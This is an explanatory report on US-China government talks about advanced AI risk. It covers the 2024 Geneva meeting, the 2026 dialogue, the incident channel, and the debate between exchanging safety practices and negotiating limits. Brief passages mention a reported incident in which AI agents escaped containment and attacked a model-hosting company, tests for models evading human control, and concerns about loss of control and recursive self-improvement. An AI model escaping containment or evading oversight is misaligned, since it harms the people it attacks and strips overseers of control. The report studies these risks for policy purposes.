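# Talks between rival states on advanced AI safety, and what to negotiate first

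## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading builders of advanced artificial intelligence, and in September 2026 their governments opened a formal dialogue on its risks. By late November they had announced one session of talks and a plan for a line on which each could warn the other of a serious AI incident. The United States also reported an understanding about human control of military AI, but China did not. They had published no rule on what either country may build. Meanwhile, Washington kept tightening restrictions on China's access to the chips used to train AI systems, and President Trump kept telling interviewers that the United States was far ahead.

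A government that agrees to such talks still has to decide whether to demand something in return for attending, and what to discuss first. It could start by asking how the other side tests its frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), contains accidents and protects its systems from theft, or it could start by negotiating limits on AI.

### The vocabulary

*Unconditional talks* are talks that neither side has to make concessions to enter and that neither side suspends over disputes on other subjects. For example, talks are unconditional if two delegations meet as planned to compare safety tests in the same week that one government tightens its trade restrictions. *Linkage* means making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. Beijing would be using linkage if it refused to discuss AI accidents until Washington relaxed its export controls on chips. Sun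 Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing was addressing this danger in May 2026 when he told the news agency AFP that leaving chips to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

*Limits* are agreed ceilings or bans on what a state may build, train or deploy, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any one model. *Conduct rules* are agreed ways of behaving that set no ceiling on numbers or capability, such as a promise to test every model before release. *Practices* are what a state or company already does to test its systems, control accidents and prevent theft, and governments can describe them to each other without agreeing on any rule. *Verification* is how one side checks that the other keeps an agreement, classically by using satellites to photograph missile silos.

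Diplomats call talks between governments *Track 1* and talks between unofficial experts *Track 2*. The Geneva meeting of May 2024, described below, was Track 1. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 Track 2 dialogues on AI since October 2019, and each institution has published three reports on what the field's terms mean (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*).

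### Geneva, and two years without a second meeting

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier, at Woodside, California, that government experts should talk about the risks of advanced systems. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, four other ministries and agencies, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

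Each government then issued its own readout, or official summary of the talks. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* summarizes the Chinese readout, in which Beijing objected strongly to American pressure on China's AI sector, including export controls on chips. The White House statement did not mention chips. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

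Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a US delegation of technical experts facing a Chinese delegation of political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs attributes this mismatch to the two sides' different purposes. The foreign ministry's department for North America led for China, apparently because Beijing saw the dialogue as another way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

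Sources emphasize different reasons why nothing followed. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a person who dealt with the incoming Trump team during the transition recalls urging it to continue the dialogue and finding its outlook "far more laissez-faire". The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on staffing: generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials had run the channel, and no institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them supported it. That seems to conflict with the Brookings account, which refers to "technical experts". Judging by their titles, Chhabra and Center were technology-policy officials rather than people who test models, which may fully explain the disagreement.

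Neither explanation accounts for the whole period without a second session. The Biden administration stayed in office for eight months after Geneva and didn't hold one either. As of September 2026, the Geneva meeting was still the last official AI dialogue between the two countries, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Geopolitechs notes that after Trump's return, the real bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power.

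In November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Before the 2026 talks began, the Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It covers only that decision and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice on which the decision is based.

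### The decision to talk again

The Trump administration changed course in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic withheld from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. Alarm over Mythos in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

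On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement, which the Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. The American comments came in interviews and were mixed. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

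Bessent described a security problem that the two governments share and might solve between themselves. Guo instead spoke of promoting AI's development and improving AI governance for the benefit of the whole international community, which fits Beijing's long-standing wish to see the United Nations at the centre of AI rules.

### September: a session inside the trade talks

By July, several sources had told Reuters that the first session would be in September, with Bessent leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Expectations were modest. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model.

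The session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, held in the United States. Economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on Sunday 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks for their governments, also presided over the AI session.

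The AI dialogue has this setting because it grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had put Bessent in charge of, the Asia Society explains. The Treasury has done little work on AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate with many agencies that know more about it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in the American government on evaluating frontier models, but it has no power over what companies release. The Asia Society argues that China has no evaluator of frontier models with clear authority either.

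The two men who negotiate tariffs are also responsible for the AI talks, so either could easily make agreement on one issue depend on concessions on the other. But as a cabinet secretary and a vice premier, they outrank everyone who took part in the Geneva talks and can promise more.

### The Washington summit and its two accounts

Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. That evening the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The White House also announced a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue and a channel as part of an eight-point consensus, and said the next round would be in November.

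The two governments agreed on the substance but differed over the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and Chinese reports kept calling the talks the China-US artificial intelligence dialogue. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability. The Trump administration uses it as a synonym for AI, so the scope is probably the same in both accounts. Still, the two governments will have to agree on which incidents to report, and they are starting with different terms for the technology.

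Trump described the discussion less favorably than his fact sheet did. He told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Arabic version of his remarks in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same remarks, he called the talks on the subject lengthy but also said the two leaders had not spent much time on it.

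The AI items were a small part of a large package. Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026) summarizes the White House fact sheet, listing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and a call by Trump for three-way arms-control talks with Russia. The summary does not make the AI dialogue conditional on any other item. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

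The incident channel is the most concrete of the AI results. It is what arms-control specialists call a *confidence-building measure*, a step, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, that reduces the chance of misjudgement without reducing anyone's arms. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

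### What each side wanted from November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

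Bessent was describing an exchange of practices and one conduct rule. In the reported passages of his speech, he proposed no limits and described what the United States expected, which is weaker than an agreement. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published in the weeks before the speech by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed topics in a different order. It drew on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The first topic was a shared way of grading AI risks, including a definition of "major risk". The second was rules for incident reporting, covering which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if one side fails to report. The last was a wider forum in which more countries would have a voice.

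Bessent's remarks and the Chinese list both cover incident warnings. The list has no direct counterpart to Bessent's interest in testing before release, though to grade risks together, negotiators would almost certainly have to discuss how each side measures them. The list also suggests consequences for failing to report, which goes further than anything Bessent described. But it comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentator, so it is evidence of Chinese thinking rather than an official position.

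### Shenzhen: one meeting, two versions of human control

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes him. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives the Chinese version, quoting Xinhua, the state news agency. The table shows both versions beside the Lima statement.

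| Occasion | Speaker or account | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi, as the Asia Society words it | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in AsiaOne | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, same interview | no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" |
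| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi to Trump, from Xinhua in Rediff | "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

The Chinese account does not contain the agreement that Bessent described. Xinhua's sentence describes something Xi told Trump the two countries should work on together, and it does not mention armed forces. The Czech site Centrum.cz found the same general wording in the foreign ministry's readout, which mentions no specific limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks.

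Bessent's two versions differ. The first covers every military decision in which AI takes part, down to a drone's choice of target. The second covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general might satisfy it by signing the plan for a whole campaign. Centrum.cz similarly points out that the American government has not explained whether approving an operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm each strike.

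The two presidents may have shared only a general sentiment, which Bessent reported more firmly than Beijing was willing to publish, or Xi may have agreed in the meeting and his ministry chose vaguer wording. The published record does not show which happened, and it is also unclear whether anyone could verify such a pledge. For now, the Lima statement is the more definite of the two because it specifies the decision it covers.

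Trump's other remarks that week do not clarify what the two countries agreed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported.

Events around the meeting offer some evidence that the two governments will talk even while they quarrel. On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Bloomberg's report in Mint adds that the National Security Council and Bessent's own department, the Treasury, had directed and written the rule. The presidents still met three days later.

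### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met again in November. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade consultations, but it cited no document or official for the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, says only that the next dialogue was due in November. News searches from 20 November onwards found no report of a session on the 27th or any other day.

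The White House may also regard the leaders' own meeting at APEC in Shenzhen as enough to meet the deadline. Its fact sheet promised an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took to mean that meeting. The Chinese reports, however, clearly refer to a separate session.

The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a collapse of the truce would quickly show whether the two governments are willing to keep talking about AI when they are in open dispute over trade.

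## The case for talking first and learning each other's practices

Several former American officials, negotiators and researchers think the two governments should hold regular talks on AI however badly the rest of the relationship is going, and should begin by explaining to each other how they test advanced models and keep them under control. Some expect this to lead to agreed limits, while others would be content if it never did.

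The most senior advocate of talks cited here is Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser. In Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, he calls for sustained, high-level diplomacy on AI risk while both countries compete for the lead. In office, Sullivan worked to keep the United States ahead, and he does not regret it. He argues that because the race is so intense, it would be irresponsible for the two countries to compete without discussing the dangers.

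Two other former officials, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with the researcher Karson Elmgren. Kelly served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The three went to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee and correct. Afterwards they wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that "common cause on those risks is not a concession".

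James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, is more sceptical but reaches a similar conclusion. At a Brookings event in October 2026, he said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Lewis thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He suggested discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead.

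### How the argument runs

The case for talking first starts from how little rival states know about each other's safety practices. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume it has given up on safety in order to build the most powerful system first.

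Some of these assumptions are probably out of date. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. The research group Concordia AI counted about 60 percent more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But it also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column in The Korea Times. American officials would therefore be wrong to assume either that China does nothing about safety or that Chinese companies routinely report their tests.

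Believing that the rival is reckless then becomes a reason to hurry. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Bloomberg column proposes that each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions "to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration".

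This is plausible, but it explains only part of the hurry. According to the same column, American companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another. Governments also fear losing to a careful rival. If American officials learned that Chinese laboratories tested their models well, they would have one less reason to hurry, but a well-tested Chinese model could still give China a military or commercial advantage.

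Sheehan describes how talking can correct a wrong guess. Suppose Chinese officials say that they take some risk very seriously and test for it. The Americans have no reason to take their word, but over a series of meetings they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, rather than trust in its intentions. He admits that understanding does not guarantee action, and a developer that knows how to run a test can still skip it to meet a release date.

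Talks require less of each government than a concession would, because neither gives up a chip, a model or a plan. Talks may even bring a one-sided gain. Former officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is well suited to persuading doubters in Washington, but not Beijing. If Chinese officials believed that the Americans had come to look for vulnerabilities, they would sensibly send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers.

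Better information could also show that Chinese models are less safe than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. If the talks only confirmed such findings, Washington would have more reason to hurry. Sheehan responds that the exchange should also improve practice on both sides. If Chinese testers are behind in some area, Americans could explain how to test for the danger, as long as the explanation doesn't also teach them how to build it.

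Sheehan expects the United States to learn from China too. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, but Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system that requires companies to register and test their models. Experts from industry, universities and government write the standards together. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn how such a system works from day to day, though he does not want it to copy rules designed partly to control speech.

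The last step concerns limits, and matters only to people who eventually want them. Negotiators cannot write a useful limit until they mean the same thing by its terms. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the dialogue as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, cites a promise the two governments made during Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015. Each agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

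He sees the same trouble ahead with AI. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology industry from foreigners. Singer also describes tests for extreme risks in both countries as new, technically complex and largely without common standards. A treaty forbidding the release of any model that can help design a pathogen, for instance, would have little effect until both governments accepted the same test for that ability.

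### No entry price and no suspension

Supporters of this view think neither side should make concessions in exchange for talks. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington eased export controls and Beijing promised stronger safety measures. In their July commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander agree, and add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back the capabilities of Chinese models, which is the purpose of export controls.

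Sheehan's reason is that making advanced AI safe means solving a problem that keeps changing, and he doubts that a government would do this well as a half-hearted favour to a rival. A ministry that ordered tests only to get chips, for example, would have no motive to look hard for bad results. He thinks the Americans should leave if the Chinese side is interested only in bargaining. His one condition therefore concerns the purpose of the talks, and a serious participant would give up nothing by meeting it.

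Setting preconditions for talks would also confirm Beijing's suspicions about their purpose. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. Chinese officials have seen Washington repeatedly cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

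The argument against suspending talks draws on past crises. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. Kimmel lists earlier retreats from dialogue after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese jet. If AI talks followed the same pattern, they would stop during a crisis, when misreading the other side's systems could do the most harm.

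*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) argues that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if they meet on a regular schedule, keep the scope narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in it. It takes the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea as its model. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for "a habit of talking". Regular talks can still be broken off, however, and the dialogues that China ended in 2022 included military ones.

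Kimmel wants disputes over export controls to stay in the economic channels that already handle them, so that they do not take over the safety talks. The arrangement that the two governments chose in September fits this advice badly, because the AI dialogue now also runs through an economic channel.

### Exchange as a first stage and exchange as the goal

People who accept the argument so far disagree about where talks should lead. Kimmel would begin with a working group that shares information with little effort and then "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". He thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term, but hopes the exchange will lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements. Kyle Chan of Brookings has a similar plan, which he calls "selective sharing". According to China Daily, the two sides would start with limited information about worrying incidents,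 some of it already public, and gradually share more. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes that the governments discuss the pace of development from the first session.

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet often and share information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. They see this exchange as the goal, and say the parties should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Neither side would adopt a test or a safeguard in return for a promise from the other. A November 2025 commentary in China Daily made a similar argument, that the two countries could share the science of testing models and analysing incidents while keeping different laws.

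MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Sheehan, whose Carnegie essay calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would separately advance the technology and reduce its risks, because doing so served its own security. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within each country. The exchange would help officials make those decisions with better methods and a more accurate understanding of the rival.

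The American government's stated plan is close to this. Bessent told a New York audience in November that he expected to exchange testing practices, and he also urged them to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander offer the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model for what such talks might produce. In their reading, each president already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of the decision to use these weapons, and neither made his policy depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

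Sullivan, who was in office at the time, remembers a difficult negotiation that took more than a year to produce the single sentence. Chinese officials were inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that even a statement that requires no concessions from either government can take a year to word, and that the experts in a "non-negotiated" exchange should expect to negotiate as soon as they want to publish something jointly.

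The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also wants the two countries to go no further than exchange, but for a different reason. Its *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but treats any enforceable limit on American companies as an advantage for competitors. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Sheehan does not object to binding agreements, but he thinks enforceable ones are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) describes two countries that are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. If China offered a limit that inspectors could check, Sheehan would presumably want to explore it, while R Street would want to refuse.

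MacCarthy and Schonander also allow that the talks might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. That puts them closer to Kimmel than their language suggests. Unlike them, though, he would plan the early sessions with later agreements in mind.

The choice affects what delegates are willing to say. If both delegations believe that the information they share now will later be used to set a ceiling, each has a reason to withhold anything that might count against it. Yuyuan Tantian's fear of containment and R Street's fear of creeping treaties are similar worries from opposite sides, and both would make officials guarded. Yet if the exchange is designed not to lead to anything further, agencies have less reason to send their best people or to record answers in a form that anyone could later compare. On balance, the modest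 version looks easier to start, but Kimmel's looks more likely to produce something that negotiators can use.

### What to discuss

The proposals overlap a good deal, as the table shows. A red team is a group of people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find before release.

| Proposal | On the agenda | Kept off it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
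| Brookings (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; errors that could cripple critical infrastructure; how each side tests for and reduces these risks | Export controls; pressure on China to restrict open-source models; Chinese access to American models | Technical experts from government agencies, with senior officials to match China's |
| Sheehan | Tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control; how each country regulates AI | Looser chip controls in return for more safety | Governments, with unofficial experts on less sensitive subjects |
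| Singer | How to test for extreme risks and organise red teams | "Chips for safety"; a grand bargain on AI competition | Governments, with American officials drawing on frontier developers |
| Kimmel | Biological, chemical, nuclear and similar threats; non-state actors; nuclear risk | Export controls; censorship | Officials, who consult companies, scientists and safety organisations and keep the decisions |

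Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, which makes it hard to preserve the developer's safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese practice is riskier on this subject, but they would limit the discussion to the technical problem of making these models more secure, which they regard as unsolved. They would not press China to release fewer open models, because nearly all of its models are open and Beijing would take the pressure as an attack on its industry. The American government also encourages open models at home.

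They also exclude Chinese access to the most capable American models, though that access could help Chinese institutions find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

Kimmel tried to find out which subjects could survive political tension. He asked seven former American officials with experience of formal talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate twelve topics. They scored each topic from one to five for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated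 only two topics as more likely than not to succeed: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about almost everything.

Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, drawn from his contacts and their referrals, is too small to settle anything. Still, those who had taken part in talks with Chinese officials were more pessimistic, and neither of the topics they favoured is mainly an exchange of testing methods. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons threats from current or near-future models, controls on models to protect biosecurity, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He says the first three ranked highly because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align, and he would start with those topics.

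### Whom to send

Almost everyone who makes these proposals brings up Geneva. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, complains that Beijing did not put a technical body, such as the Ministry of Science and Technology, in charge. He said in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling* that if China had been serious about dialogue, it would probably have given leading roles to the people who knew the technology best. Singer, like Geopolitechs, blames the two sides' different purposes, and says the Chinese diplomats came to get export controls lifted.

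These complaints come from the American side, and the mismatch between the delegations may have been a symptom of the governments' different aims. If Singer is right about what each government wanted, Chinese engineers with the same instructions would also have raised export controls. Better delegations help only after the two governments have agreed what the meeting is for. Sullivan judges the Geneva talks less harshly than his former colleague does. He accepts that they produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

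MacCarthy and Schonander want the new talks to include both senior officials and technical experts. In July they reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. They advised Washington to match the rank of any such envoy and to bring qualified technical people as well. Chan says that approval from China's top leadership matters because it shows that Beijing wants to engage.

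The September arrangement put senior officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, in charge. R Street thinks the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety", and fears that finance ministries will produce formal frameworks and measurable commitments because those look good at a summit. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would keep both men in charge because they can connect AI risk to the wider US-China relationship. It would add the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to coordinate the scientific work, and hold quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups continuing in between. Bishop drafted the plan with the AI model Astra and doubts that politics will permit it.

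Much of the expertise is outside both governments. Godek and Elmgren would give technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists their own subgroups under a coordinating group. Singer wants American officials to work closely with frontier developers, partly so that nobody gives away secrets by accident, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. As an easy first step, Kimmel suggests that Washington ask the public which AI safety efforts would suffer if the Chinese government took no part, just as it asked for comments when it was setting up a board to discuss tariffs with China.

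### Talk as a substitute for action

Kimmel sets out the main objection to his own position, which is that Chinese negotiators have good reason to concede very little and that long talks prolong a status quo that suits Beijing in some fields. He also suspects that either government, Washington included, may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue adds a point of agreement to an otherwise contentious summit document, makes leaders look responsible and delays binding rules. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), which favours confidence-building over arms control, acknowledges that the process "may also become an end in itself".

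He replies that the critics' complaints are fair but do not make cooperation hopeless. China has been slow to honour earlier promises on hacking and trade, and its developers have trained models on the output of American ones. If trade officials deal with export controls, and both sides accept that they will never agree on censorship, cooperation could still reduce dangers that threaten both countries. This shows that talks can be useful, but they might still crowd out something more useful.

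Sheehan's parallel tracks address part of that. If neither government makes its own safety work wait for the other's, a stalled dialogue should not delay that work. He offers less to those who think limits are necessary. He grants that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would need to adapt quickly, but he does not say how anyone would know when that point had come, and neither do Kimmel, MacCarthy and Schonander.

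At the Brookings event, Sheehan and Chan hoped the November session would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. But both are ways of continuing to talk, so two governments that wanted only to talk could deliver them.

A harder test would be what each side had learned. After a year of sessions, American officials should be able to describe which tests a leading Chinese developer runs before a release, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails, and Chinese officials should be able to do the same for an American company. If they could not, the exchange would have failed at its own purpose. People who want to negotiate limits right away doubt that the two governments have a year to find out whether it works.

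## The case for negotiating limits now

The plan to learn first and negotiate later depends on having time. Its critics fear that officials will spend a year or two comparing tests while companies build systems that no later agreement could control, so they want limits discussed from the first session. Few ask for an immediate halt, and several of their proposals would not restrict anything yet.

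### Asking for a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI progress, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. One of their main worries was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over building their successors and capabilities might grow faster than people could understand or control them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi endorses the request but points out that the signatories want mechanisms for future use, not a change of pace now.

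The signatories appealed to a government because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The signatories think countries face the same problem, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

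The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed an agenda for the September dialogue based on the letter. It wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing on a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Americans would then ask directly whether China was open to developing ways to slow AI down if the danger became serious enough. The two sides would agree on a narrow definition of such a danger and set up a working group to compare how each already uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of AI development. They would also commit to publishing their latest research on controlling models and on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

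The Center did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but it asked for an emergency line and a joint presidential statement about loss of control. The two governments announced an incident channel and further talks, but neither published a definition of the danger or mentioned slowing down.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought that if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached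 critical abilities, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. On this view, earlier limits are not always better, because slowing down too early wastes time that would be valuable later.

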